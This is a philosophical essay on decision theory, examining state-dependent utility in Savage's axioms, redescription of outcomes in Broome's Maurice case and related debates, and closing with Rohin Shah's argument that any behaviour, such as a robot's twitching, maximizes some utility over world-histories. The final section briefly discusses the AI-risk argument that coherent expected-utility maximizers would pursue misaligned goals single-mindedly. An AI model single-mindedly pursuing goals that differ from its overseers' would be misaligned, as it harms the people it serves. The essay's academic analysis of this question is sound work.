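Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls the husband Mr. Smith and works out several ways he might react to his wife's death. In one of them he becomes cautious, because without her support he would give up his more ambitious projects. Suppose she is equally likely to live or die, and x dollars have a utility of x if she lives and √x if she dies. Smith can bet either that the operation fails or that it succeeds and he also draws the one red card out of five, which has a probability of 1/10. With $100 at stake, the bet on the card has an expected utility of 1/10 · 100 = 10 and the bet on failure 1/2 · 10 = 5, so he prefers the card. With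 $9 at stake, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 1.5, so he prefers to bet on failure. His preference reverses even though his beliefs stay the same, which violates P4.

In another version, Smith will become an ascetic devoted to prayer if his wife dies. Money will then only be a burden to him, so x dollars will have a utility of −x. This time the operation has a two-thirds chance of success. Before he knows the outcome, he prefers a dollar to nothing, since its expected utility is 2/3 · 1 − 1/3 · 1 = 1/3. Given that the operation fails, he prefers nothing to a dollar, and this reversal violates P3. Savage's method of inferring beliefs from bets also gives an absurd result. A bet that pays a dollar if the operation fails is worth −1/3 to Smith, and one that pays a dollar if something impossible happens is worth 0, so the method implies that he considers his wife's death less likely than the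 impossible.

Baccelli denies that P4 is a compelling requirement of rationality. He says the consistency it demands belongs to the technique for measuring beliefs, and we should be slow to demand it of the beliefs and desires themselves. This seems right. P4 requires Smith to have the same attitude to risk whether or not his wife has died, and it would be strange to call a widower irrational for becoming more careful. Economists who study insurance routinely let the utility of money depend on a person's health, and nobody thinks this makes the people they model irrational.

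The man we started with, for whom every dollar loses three quarters of its value if his wife dies, violates neither axiom. He always prefers more money to less, and because his wife's death would reduce the value of every prize by the same factor, which of two bets he prefers never depends on the stakes. Savage's theorem therefore applies to him, but it gets his beliefs wrong by assigning him a probability of 4/5 that his wife will live. The axioms do exclude the cautious husband and the ascetic, though neither has done anything wrong.

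### The sixth egg

In Savage's theory, having something outright means choosing a constant act, one that yields the same consequence in every state. He needs these acts throughout. One consequence is better than another if the agent prefers the constant act that yields it. A bet on rain combines parts of two constant acts, so that the agent gets the prize if it rains and the lesser consequence if it doesn't. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, point out that Savage's proof depends on every consequence having a constant act, although he never states this as an axiom.

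An example from Savage's own book shows how much this assumes. John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette and left him to finish it. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies on the table.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |
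| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |

The table contains six different consequences and two states, so John has 6 · 6 = 36 acts to rank. He is considering three of them, none of which is constant. One of the other 33 is the constant act that yields a six-egg omelette whether or not the egg is rotten. If the egg is rotten, this act requires John to make a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a bad one.

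Most decision problems have the same feature. Gaifman and Liu imagine a traveller whose flight is cancelled. She can arrive by plane if the flight leaves, but Savage's theory also includes an act on which she arrives by plane when no plane took off. A woman in Savage's book buys a tennis racket instead of a bathing suit, and she must rank an act on which she enjoys a swim with her friends while sitting on the beach holding the racket.

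Gaifman and Liu accept that decision theorists routinely use hypothetical cases, but they distinguish ordinary hypothetical cases from physical impossibilities. John can perhaps imagine the miraculous omelette, but Savage also requires him to take the miracle seriously enough to compare it with his real options and give it a utility on the same scale. Savage's answer to Aumann requires the same of a man whose wife may be dying.

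### Dollars and yen

Even an agent who could rank all the impossible acts would leave a gap in Savage's argument. His theorem says that an agent who satisfies the axioms has a single probability function, but this holds only if we insist that utility does not depend on the state. Let p(s) be the probability of state s and u(x) the utility of consequence x. Choose any positive number k(s) for each state, multiply the state's probability by it and divide the state's utilities by it:

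q(s) = k(s) · p(s) and v(x, s) = u(x) / k(s).

The factor cancels in every state, so for any act f,

Σ q(s) · v(f(s), s) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)).

If the new probabilities don't add up to 1, we can divide them all by their total. This changes the value of every act in the same proportion, so the ranking of acts stays the same. For Aumann's man, Savage's theorem gives probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5 and makes a dollar worth the same in both states. If we set k = 5/8 for the state in which his wife lives and k = 5/2 for the state in which she dies, the probabilities return to 1/2 each, and a dollar is again worth four times as much if she lives.

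In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the point with currencies, and two states are enough to follow it. Suppose an agent thinks two states equally likely and values money in proportion to the number of dollars. In state 1 a dollar is worth 100 yen, and in state 2 it is worth 125. An act that pays a yen in state 1 and b yen in state 2 is worth

1/2 · a/100 + 1/2 · b/125 = (5a + 4b)/1000.

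An agent who valued money in proportion to the number of yen, and gave the states probabilities of 5/9 and 4/9, would value the same act at (5a + 4b)/9. The two formulas differ only by a constant factor, so they rank all acts alike. The agent doesn't care which state a $10 prize depends on, but it would rather have a 1,000-yen prize depend on state 1, where 1,000 yen are worth $10, than on state 2, where they are worth $8. Someone who assumes that dollars keep their value across states will say that the agent thinks the states equally likely, while someone who assumes this of yen will say that it thinks state 1 more likely, and no bet in either currency will settle who is right. P3 and P4 hold on both descriptions, because "the same consequence in every state" means a fixed number of dollars on the first and a fixed number of yen on the second.

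Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we can describe every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms as thinking all states equally likely, and attribute the differences in their behaviour to what they want in each state. We can't even tell from behaviour which states an agent considers possible. Baccelli's earlier paper describes a political expert who believes that a candidate she detests will win, and who sees this as such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her if it happened. She would stake nothing on his victory at any odds, just as if she were certain he would lose.

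This leaves the agent's desires better determined than her beliefs. Baccelli notes that however we shift factors between probability and utility, she ranks consequences in the same order in every non-null state and is equally averse to risk in all of them. But we cannot learn from her choices whether a given prize matters more to her in one state than in another, which is what Aumann asked about.

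### Whether the axioms exclude people who care about states

The ascetic is a good example for anyone who thinks Savage's theory limits what an agent can want, because his desires are easy to understand and yet violate P3. The relabelling argument we used for the paperclip agent does not apply to him. If we swap consequences in the same way in every state, a coherent agent remains coherent under Savage's axioms, as it did under von Neumann and Morgenstern's. But we get the ascetic by starting with a man who always wants more money and swapping large sums with small ones only in the state where his wife dies. Savage's axioms are therefore neutral about whether an agent wants money or wants to be rid of it, but they require him to want the same thing in every state.

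Defenders of neutrality can reply that we described the consequences badly. The ascetic wants money only if his wife is alive, so the consequences should include whether she is. He then prefers "$100 and a living wife" to "nothing and a living wife", and "nothing and a dead wife" to "$100 and a dead wife". Since these are four different consequences, he has not reversed any preference. Redescribing outcomes is a general way to rescue apparently incoherent agents, but it causes a particular problem in Savage's theory.

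"$100 and a living wife" now needs its own constant act, which must yield a living wife even if the operation kills her. We could use his wife's life as the prize to find out, by Savage's method, whether the man expects the operation to succeed. On the first bet, she lives if the operation succeeds and dies if it fails. On the second, she dies if it succeeds and lives if it fails. If he prefers the first bet, he thinks success more likely. But nobody could offer him the second, and he may have no idea how he feels about it. As we write more of what a person cares about into the consequences, fewer of them can occur in more than one state. If we write the state itself into every consequence, each can occur in only one state, and no constant act is possible.

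So the redescription keeps the axioms from excluding anyone's concerns, but it requires everyone to have preferences about impossible situations. A man violates Savage's completeness requirement if he has no view on whether he would like a situation in which an operation has killed his wife and she is nevertheless alive, and it is odd to call him incoherent for that.

It is more plausible to accept Baccelli's view of P4 and extend it to P3. If both axioms serve to make bets a reliable measure of belief, the cautious husband and the ascetic are people whose beliefs bets don't reliably measure. Content neutrality then survives, because the axioms that exclude them are not requirements of coherence. But anyone who takes this view should not claim that coherence alone gives an agent a unique set of probabilities. Constructivists can accept this without much difficulty and say that there is no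 fact about whether the agent in the currency example thinks in dollars or yen. Realists hold that there is such a fact and that the agent's choices don't reveal it.

### What it costs to avoid the problem

The most direct response is to give up P3 and P4 and let utility depend on the state, so that the theory no longer excludes the cautious husband and the ascetic. But according to *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, a survey of such theories, an agent's observable choices then do not identify the agent's probabilities when the agent cannot influence the states. The survey suggests using hypothetical preferences as well.

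For example, we might ask Aumann's man to imagine that his wife's chances are even. Suppose he says he would then give up $1 if she lives in return for $4 if she dies. A dollar is therefore worth four times as much to him if she lives. If he actually wants $12 in return, the remaining factor of 3 must come from his beliefs, so he thinks she is three times as likely to live as to die. Karni and Schmeidler use related evidence in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, namely how a person's preferences between acts change when new information makes some states more or less likely.

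These methods depend on what the man says he would prefer if he believed something he may not believe. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way. That is a serious loss for economists who valued Savage's theorem because it seemed to base beliefs on choices alone. And if we are relying on what the man tells us, we could perhaps just ask him what he thinks his wife's chances are.

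Drèze and others hoped to stay closer to actual choices by studying people who can influence which state occurs. How much a man will pay for a better surgeon, for instance, might reveal something about his preferences. Economists call such situations moral hazard. Their usual example is a manager who can make high profits more likely by working harder, though she dislikes the extra effort. Both the probabilities of the states and the utility of what she gets then depend on which act she chooses.

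Baccelli shows that this is not enough in general, because an agent whose probabilities and utilities both depend on her act can behave exactly as Savage's theory predicts. In his example there are three states. One act, f, pays 49, 25 and 1 in them, and another act, g, pays 2, 2 and 32. The ordinary description gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and lets utility equal money, so that f is worth 25 and g is worth 8. On the alternative description, choosing f changes the probabilities to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, and the utility of x is √x. The expected utility of f is then

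(12 · 7 + 17 · 5 + 6 · 1)/35 = 5,

which is the utility of 25 for certain. Choosing g changes the probabilities to 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and the utility of x becomes its logarithm to base 2. The expected utility of g is (1 + 5)/2 = 3, which is the utility of 8 for certain. Both descriptions make f as good as 25 and g as good as 8, and Baccelli proves that one can construct such alternatives for any number of acts. Somebody who thinks her choices affect the odds may therefore choose exactly like somebody who thinks they don't. In these cases her choices fail to identify her attitude to risk as well as her beliefs.

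Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's first six axioms but challenge his use of constant acts. They prove that two are enough, provided the agent is not indifferent between them. Suppose John's two constant acts give him nothing and ten dollars, whatever happens to the egg. We assign these outcomes utilities of 0 and 1, and use bets with a ten-dollar prize to find his probabilities. A six-egg omelette is possible only if the egg is good, which we can suppose he thinks is 80 percent likely. We then offer him an act that yields the omelette if the egg is good and nothing otherwise. If he finds this exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of ten dollars, the utility of the omelette is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This method finds the utility without requiring John to imagine a six-egg omelette with a rotten egg in it.

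Their theorem covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences. Gaifman and Liu think a theory of realistic decisions needs no more than this. The restriction also lets them drop Savage's seventh axiom, and so avoid the bound on utility that was a problem for the paperclip agent. A bigger limitation is that their method does not solve Aumann's problem. If the two constant acts are nothing and ten dollars, and ten dollars are worth four times as much to the man if his wife lives, the method gives the same mistaken probability, 4/5, as Savage's. To avoid this, the man would need two things whose difference in value to him is the same whether she lives or dies, and it is not obvious that a man in his position has them.

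Richard Jeffrey's theory does without constant acts altogether. In his theory an agent ranks propositions, including propositions about what she does, and there is no separate list of consequences to combine with every state. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it might be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. For a proposition A and a set of mutually exclusive possibilities B₁, B₂ and so on, one of which must hold,

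V(A) = Σ P(Bᵢ given A) · V(A and Bᵢ).

Aumann's man presents no difficulty here. He can value the propositions "I win $100 and my wife lives" and "I win $100 and my wife dies" as differently as he likes, and he doesn't have to value an impossible outcome in which he wins $100 and his wife is both dead and alive.

Gaifman and Liu acknowledge that Jeffrey avoids the constant acts, but say that his system has other serious problems. One is that it judges an act partly by what the act is a sign of, even when the act doesn't cause it. If husbands who buy a black suit before the operation have usually heard bad news from the surgeon, buying one may look undesirable to the man, even though buying it cannot harm his wife.

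Another problem is that the agent's ranking may still fail to settle what she believes. Set the desirability of a proposition that is certainly true at 0. Suppose the man thinks that his wife is equally likely to live or die, and that these have desirabilities of 1 and −1, with every other proposition in between. Now replace P and V by

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + V(A)/2) and V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + V(A)/2).

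The new desirabilities rank all propositions in the same order as the old ones did. They are still averages of the required kind, because P′(A) · V′(A) = P(A) · V(A) for every A. Yet he now gives his wife a 3/4 chance of living, and the desirabilities are 2/3 if she lives and −2 if she dies. We can construct alternatives like this whenever desirability has an upper or a lower limit, by replacing the 1/2 with a small enough number. Jeffrey's theory therefore yields unique probabilities only for agents whose desirabilities have no limit in either direction, and Savage's axioms exclude such agents.

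## Maurice the traveller, and how finely outcomes are described

Aumann's ascetic does not violate Savage's axioms once the consequences include whether his wife survives. John Broome saw that the same technique can defend almost anyone against the charge of violating the axioms. If an agent can answer every such charge by describing the options more finely, the axioms exclude nothing, and their neutrality about what people want is no achievement.

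### Maurice and the polite guest

Broome's example, from his book *Weighing Goods* (1991), is a traveller called Maurice. Offered a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice prefers home, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay behind. (Going to Rome instead of the mountains doesn't seem cowardly to him, only cultured.) With H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences are

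H ≻ R, R ≻ M and M ≻ H.

By transitivity, the first two preferences require H ≻ M, but Maurice prefers M to H. No utility function can represent his preferences, because u(H) would have to be greater than itself.

Yet Maurice seems to know what he is doing. To him, a weekend at home after turning down Rome is restful, and a weekend at home after turning down a mountain is shameful. If we call the first Hᵣ and the second Hₘ, his preferences become

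Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ,

and the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent them.

Politeness can also make preferences circular. In *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, Hadrien Mamou adapts a case from the economist Amartya Sen. Your host offers you one of two pieces of fruit and keeps the other. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but you take the small apple over the big one because leaving your host the small one would be rude. The circle disappears if we count a big apple that leaves the host an orange and a big apple that leaves the host a small apple as different outcomes.

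*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) discusses Sen's original version, in which a guest takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake, but takes the smaller of the remaining two when the largest is missing. Someone who picked the best slice by a fixed ranking would not do this, since removing a slice she didn't want could not change which of the others was best. If we describe the slices as "largest", "second largest" and so on, however, the guest takes the second largest both times. Sen meant the example to show that purely formal conditions on choice cannot be all there is to rationality, not to save the axioms.

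### Allais's choices with regret added

The most famous use of redescription concerns the Allais paradox, introduced earlier with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasizes that Allais meant it as an argument about how a rational man would choose, not as a record of people's mistakes. Allais accepted neutrality about ends. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, quotes him as writing in 1979 that "Ends are completely arbitrary", apart from the condition of consistency. But Allais disputed whether consistency requires the independence axiom.

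In the standard version, somebody draws one of a hundred numbered balls and pays out in millions of francs:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, first choice | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble, first choice | 500 | 0, with regret | 100 |
| Safe, second choice | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gamble, second choice | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to play safe in the first choice and gamble in the second. Without the words "with regret", no utility function fits both choices, as with the dollar prizes. With them, the two choices require

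0.11 · u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0 with regret)

and

0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0) > 0.11 · u(100).

Both inequalities hold if, for example, the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 are 0, 1 and 1.2, and the utility of 0 with regret is −2. The right-hand side of the first is then 0.10, the left-hand side of the second is 0.12, and the other side of each is 0.11. With the other three utilities fixed, the regret has to be worse than losing 100 million francs. If u(500) were 1.11 instead, a tenth as much regret would be enough.

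Baccelli and Mongin object that the redescription is incomplete, because someone who plays safe and sees ball 7 has missed 400 million francs and might regret that too. The regret on ball 11 is also harder to explain than it looks. In both choices, a gambler who draws ball 11 gets nothing and would have got 100 million by playing safe, so the regret would be equally strong both times if it came only from comparing those two payments. The redescription therefore has to assume that getting nothing hurts less when most of the other balls would also have paid nothing. That is psychologically plausible, but when Baccelli and Mongin worked the idea out with existing formal theories of regret and disappointment, they could not both preserve the axiom and reproduce Allais's choices.

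This strategy is still disputed. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, criticize Richard Bradley, who largely endorses the strategy in a 2017 book. Wolfgang Schwarz replies that he would keep the simple expected utility formula and constrain the utility function instead, though he grants that this may be less convenient for some applications. Such a constraint is harmless in a model of people who feel regret, but if all rational agents had to satisfy it, rationality would require them to have particular feelings.

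### Broome's argument

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that after such a redescription zero is no longer the same as zero. Broome turned this kind of complaint into an argument against moderate Humeans, who hold that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, but on the first description they are not transitive.
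3. On a finer description they are.
4. The same method works for everyone. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C". If every such distinction counts, transitivity forbids nothing.
5. To restore its force, we need either a rule about which outcomes may count as different or a requirement to be indifferent between some of the outcomes that do.
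6. Each of these remedies declares certain preferences irrational whatever else the agent prefers, and no Humean can accept that.
7. A moderate Humean must therefore either accept every pattern of preference, as extreme Humeans do, or stop being a Humean.

Broome favours the remedies. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His rational requirement of indifference lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but forbids preferring one to another unless they differ in that way.

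The two remedies give the same verdicts, as we can see from an investor called Herb, whom Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, invented as a sillier counterpart to Maurice. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. He can escape the circle by splitting Fiat into Fᵣ (when the alternative was Renault) and Fᵥ (when it was Volkswagen), so that

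Fᵣ ≻ R ≻ V ≻ Fᵥ,

where R and V now stand for the other two shares. Suppose the rejected share gives him no good reason to prefer one purchase of Fiat to the other. By the principle of individuation, Fᵣ and Fᵥ are then the same outcome, and the circle returns. By the requirement of indifference they may be different outcomes, but Herb must be indifferent between them, while his other preferences and transitivity require him to prefer Fᵣ.

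Maurice's distinction may be easier to justify. In Broome's view, if it really is cowardly to stay at home when one could have gone mountaineering, this makes staying at home worse and justifies the distinction. But it is hard to say in general what counts as a justification. Filipović imagines Maurice spending his weekend at home watching a documentary about mountains, and feeling silly because he refused to visit one. If feeling silly justifies a distinction, it is unclear why Herb's hatred does not. If it doesn't justify one, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that makes his weekend worse for him. Broome needs a theory of what is good to settle such cases. According to a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Bermúdez thinks that a decision theory based on what is better, rather than on what the agent prefers, could not guide action.

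### Preferences nobody can act on

Step 4 overstates what redescription achieves. On the finer description, transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer Hᵣ to M. If he preferred M to Hᵣ, his preferences would still be circular (Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hᵣ), even after splitting "home".

But Maurice can never choose between Hᵣ and M, because if mountaineering is one of his two options, staying at home is Hₘ. Broome calls a preference between two things practical if the agent could have a choice between them. He claims that without one of his remedies, rationality would put no limit on practical preferences.

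A short proof bears him out for choices between pairs. Suppose we describe each of Maurice's options by its alternative. This gives six outcomes, but only three practical comparisons:

- Hᵣ with Rₕ,
- Rₘ with Mᵣ,
- Mₕ with Hₘ.

No outcome appears in more than one comparison, so no two comparisons can conflict. We can give the preferred outcome in each pair a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0, or give both 1/2 if Maurice is indifferent. The resulting ranking of the six outcomes is complete and transitive, and it agrees with all his practical preferences. We could do the same for any number of options and any pattern of choices.

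The argument needs the word "practical", because without it step 4 is false. Somebody with views about impossible choices can still have circular preferences on the finest description. But the word also makes step 7 weaker than it sounds. The moderate Humean has to allow every pattern of practical preferences, though she can still say that some patterns of preference are irrational. Broome thinks this concession defeats her position. Whether he is right depends on whether it is worth having rules about preferences between things one could never choose between.

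### Asking Maurice

In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996), who finds Humeanism very attractive, thinks they are. In the passage Mamou quotes, Dreier proposes asking Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering because he cares about how it relates to the alternative of staying at home. If Maurice simply hasn't noticed that his preferences are circular, or has noticed and doesn't care, he is irrational. If he does care about how the two options relate, he should be able to imagine a weekend at home without the cowardice and say that he prefers it to mountaineering.

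This gives the Humean a rule that Broome overlooks in his sixth step. Two outcomes count as different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. The rule limits which distinctions an agent can appeal to, but it does not require or forbid a preference between any particular outcomes. If Maurice has all three of his practical preferences and is indifferent between Hᵣ and Hₘ, he is incoherent, and he would be equally so if the letters stood for three kinds of paperclip.

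Dreier also has a good objection to justifying distinctions from the outside. Someone else may make sense of a person's circular preferences by supposing that he cares about cowardice, but if he doesn't care about it, supposing this doesn't make his preferences coherent.

Mamou offers two counterexamples. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to home. She loves Rome even more, but going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. She seems as rational as Maurice, but nothing in her story suggests that she prefers Hᵣ to M. Mamou concludes that passing Dreier's test is not necessary for being rational. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she is so relieved at not being homesick in Rome that she does prefer Hᵣ to M. She passes the test, but her circular choices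 come from how she feels about Rome, so Mamou thinks that passing isn't sufficient either.

Mauricette is a problem only if we ask everybody Maurice's question. The outcome that she splits is Rome, and her preferences are

Rₘ ≻ M ≻ H ≻ Rₕ.

We should ask her whether she prefers Rₘ to H, and she presumably does. Alanis's preferences fit together, and coherence requires nothing more. Which feeling produced them is a question about her motives. Mamou anticipates that Dreier might test all such preferences, and objects that this asks too much, because people would have to compare many impossible pairs before they could claim to be rational. But a coherence requirement can apply to someone who never checks whether she meets it. Few people check their beliefs for logical consistency, and unchecked beliefs can still contradict each other.

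Filipović thinks Dreier's test is too weak because Herb could pass it. Herb might well rank Fiat shares bought instead of Renault above Volkswagen shares, and if he doesn't, we can stipulate that he does. But Filipović also says that Herb's only objective is a higher return. If that is true, Herb doesn't care which share he rejected, and his circular preferences are incoherent. If he does hate buying Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen, he has a second objective, which a Humean should be willing to call strange without calling it irrational.

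The more serious difficulty is finding out what people care about. Baccelli and Mongin prefer the rule based on actual preferences to Broome's, but they doubt that we can apply it outside simple cases. Sen's guest can tell us that she was being polite. But if someone who makes Allais's choices says that she wanted to avoid regret, we still don't know whether she regards getting nothing on ball 11 as two different outcomes, because regret might influence her choices in some other way.

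### Where the description comes from

Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that decision theory cannot stand on its own, because it takes outcomes as given and does not determine which outcomes are the same. As Mamou reports his view, people want things for the properties those things have. For example, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but his mother hoped to spend the evening with him and would be disappointed. He is drawn to the outing when it is described as a trip to the cinema, but put off when it is described as disappointing his mother. Pettit concludes that to tell outcomes apart we need to know which properties move people, and that we get this knowledge from our ordinary psychological understanding of one another. Mamou finds the appeal to ordinary psychology poorly supported, though it seems to describe fairly well what we did when we accepted Maurice's explanation.

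Mamou agrees that something is missing from decision theory but thinks it belongs in a separate theory. Textbook problems about drawing balls from an urn assume that the agent cares about money, not the colour of the ball. If she likes red balls, the description is wrong, and we learn nothing about her from a verdict based on it. Mamou's general point is that we can apply the axioms only by assuming that the outcomes include everything relevant to the agent. Maurice is incoherent if H, R and M include everything relevant to him, but coherent if he also needs the distinction between Hᵣ and Hₘ. He cannot claim that both descriptions are right, and the axioms do not settle which one is.

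According to Mamou, Broome's sixth step therefore fails, because moderate Humeanism concerns only which preferences are rational once outcomes are described, and neither permits nor forbids restrictions on the descriptions. This isn't enough to defend neutrality. If the separate theory of descriptions held that Maurice ought not to care about cowardice, it would limit what he can coherently want, even though the limit came from outside the axioms. Mamou concedes that an argument against Humeans might still succeed at the stage where outcomes are described.

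Richard Jeffrey's theory may seem to avoid the problem, because it values an option in the same way however finely we divide it. Suppose Maurice doesn't yet know whether his friends will propose Rome or mountaineering, and thinks that if he stays at home, the two are equally likely to be what he has turned down. With the utilities we gave him earlier, staying at home is worth

1/2 · 3 + 1/2 · 0 = 1.5,

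which puts it between Rome and mountaineering. When they propose Rome it rises to 3, and when they propose mountaineering it falls to 0. Jeffrey's formula connects the value of "home" with the values of its two versions. But we had to know that Maurice cared about cowardice before we could write those values down, and so, as Mamou says, the question of representation remains.

Dreier's rule answers the question without judging what Maurice cares about, and it still allows some preferences to count as incoherent. Mamou discusses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that will kill 600 people. Most subjects preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But most also preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certain death of 400. The two pairs of options involve the same numbers of deaths and survivors. Mamou points out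 that calling the subjects inconsistent assumes that "saved" and "not dead" describe the same outcome for them. Very few people would say they care which word is used for a survivor. The rest have no preference that could justify distinguishing the outcomes, so they can still be called inconsistent.

### Whether such preferences have a measure

Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, argues that Humeans cannot measure preferences with a utility function. He considers three things that a preference might be. The first is a liking, but likings conflict. You can rationally enjoy a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, without having a single ranking. The second is a judgment that one option is better than another. Wedgwood argues that such judgments reliably satisfy the axioms only if they amount to expectations of how good each option is,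 in which case goodness guides the agent's choices and utility is redundant. The third is a kind of choice.

His example, borrowed from Broome, is someone deciding between a career in the army and a career in the church. She regards both as eligible and neither as better. If an army post paying $500 more becomes available, the ordinary army post is no longer eligible, but the church still is. If preferring the church to the ordinary post means counting only the church, of those two, as eligible, she has this preference when the better-paid post is available and lacks it otherwise. A utility function that gives each career a fixed number cannot reproduce this.

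A Humean could reply that "the ordinary army post when a better-paid one was available" is a different outcome. Wedgwood answers that this leaves the representation theorem without the set of prospects it needs. If each outcome can occur in only one choice situation, the gambles we would use to measure its utility don't exist, and nobody can have even hypothetical preferences between them.

This argument assumes that an outcome described by its alternatives can appear in no other choice. That is true if the description mentions everything the agent could have chosen, including every gamble. Savage's constant acts disappeared for a similar reason when we wrote the whole state into every consequence. But Maurice cares about only one feature of his alternatives, which is whether he turned down mountaineering to stay at home. Suppose a friend offers him a choice between Rome and a coin toss.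 If the coin lands heads, the friend will propose a different trip to Rome, which Maurice has already decided to decline. If it lands tails, they go mountaineering. The toss is possible, and it gives him an even chance of Hᵣ or M. By varying the odds, we could place Rome on a scale between these two, just as we placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. We would also learn something about his preference between Hᵣ and M, which he could never express by choosing between them.

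The career example does not require redescription in any case. We can represent the woman by two utility functions, one for each way of settling her uncertainty about the careers:

| Career | First function | Second function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better-paid army post | 3 | 2 |
| Ordinary army post | 2 | 1 |
| Church | 1 | 3 |

We can call a career eligible if at least one function ranks it highest among those available. When the woman can choose only between the ordinary army post and the church, both are eligible. When the better-paid post is also available, the ordinary one is not. Wedgwood himself describes this method for agents whose preferences are incomplete. On this account the woman never prefers the church to the ordinary army post, and she seems to only if we equate preference with what she would choose from a particular menu. A Humean can reject that equation by taking preferences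 to be desires that reflect everything the agent cares about. Wedgwood thinks such desires would have to come from reasoning, and so would be choices or judgments. But a desire can reflect reasoning without being a judgment that anything is good.

### What it costs to keep transitivity neutral

Realists, for whom preferences reflect desires that exist apart from choices, can accept both neutrality and a transitivity axiom that rules out some combinations of preferences. They have to describe outcomes as finely as the agent's own concerns require and apply transitivity to all her preferences, including those she could never act on. Choices between pairs are then never enough to show that someone is incoherent. We also need to know what she cares about, and we may have to rely on what she tells us, as we did with Aumann's man. She can't make herself coherent just by claiming to care about a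 distinction, because she has to actually care about it, and people usually can't make themselves care at will.

The problem is worse for constructivists, because they treat preference as a summary of choice. They could include gambles like Maurice's coin toss among the choices they summarize. But if outcomes mention every alternative, transitivity still places no limit on choices between pairs, as the proof with six outcomes showed. If they instead treat a weekend at home as the same outcome whatever the alternative, transitivity does limit those choices. But then they have in effect adopted a sweeping requirement of indifference, under which nobody may care about what she has turned down. This requirement excludes Maurice and the polite guest because of what they care about.

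Filipović would describe outcomes in this coarse way and give up the claim that transitivity applies to every rational agent. Maurice could then have circular preferences and still decide sensibly, for instance by taking the first acceptable option. This keeps Maurice's concerns rational, but it rejects the first step of Broome's argument, and so the conclusion that expected utility theory applies to every rational agent. Filipović keeps the coarse description mainly because people cannot trade finer outcomes. Someone who sells Maurice his trips and buys them back can take money from him on every round, however Maurice describes his weekends at home.

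## The robot that only twitches, and preferences over whole histories

Maurice's weekends at home differ according to what he has turned down. We can go further and let each outcome be a complete world-history, including every action the agent takes. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that if preferences may range over world-histories, any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches then counts as an expected utility maximizer, just as a paperclip maximizer does.

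Shah was criticizing the argument that very intelligent AI systems will be coherent, that coherent systems maximize expected utility, and that anything that maximizes expected utility will pursue its goals single-mindedly, which is dangerous if its goals differ from ours. He thought the last step was a mistake. His objection also matters for content neutrality, because if coherence permits every kind of behaviour, it leaves agents free to want anything only because it places no constraints on them.

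### Eight histories

Suppose a robot can either twitch (T) or keep still (S), and acts three times. Its policy is a rule that prescribes an action for every situation it might reach. Let us say that it twitches first and after that always does the opposite of what it did last. Shah's construction gives a history one unit of utility for each action that the policy prescribes at that point, and nothing for any other action:

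| History | First action | Second action | Third action | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TTS | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| TST | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| TSS | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| STT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| STS | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SST | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SSS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy leads to TST, the only history with a utility of 3. It remains the best policy after a fault. If a fault keeps the robot still at the first step, the robot can get at most 2, and it gets 2 by twitching and then keeping still, as the policy prescribes.

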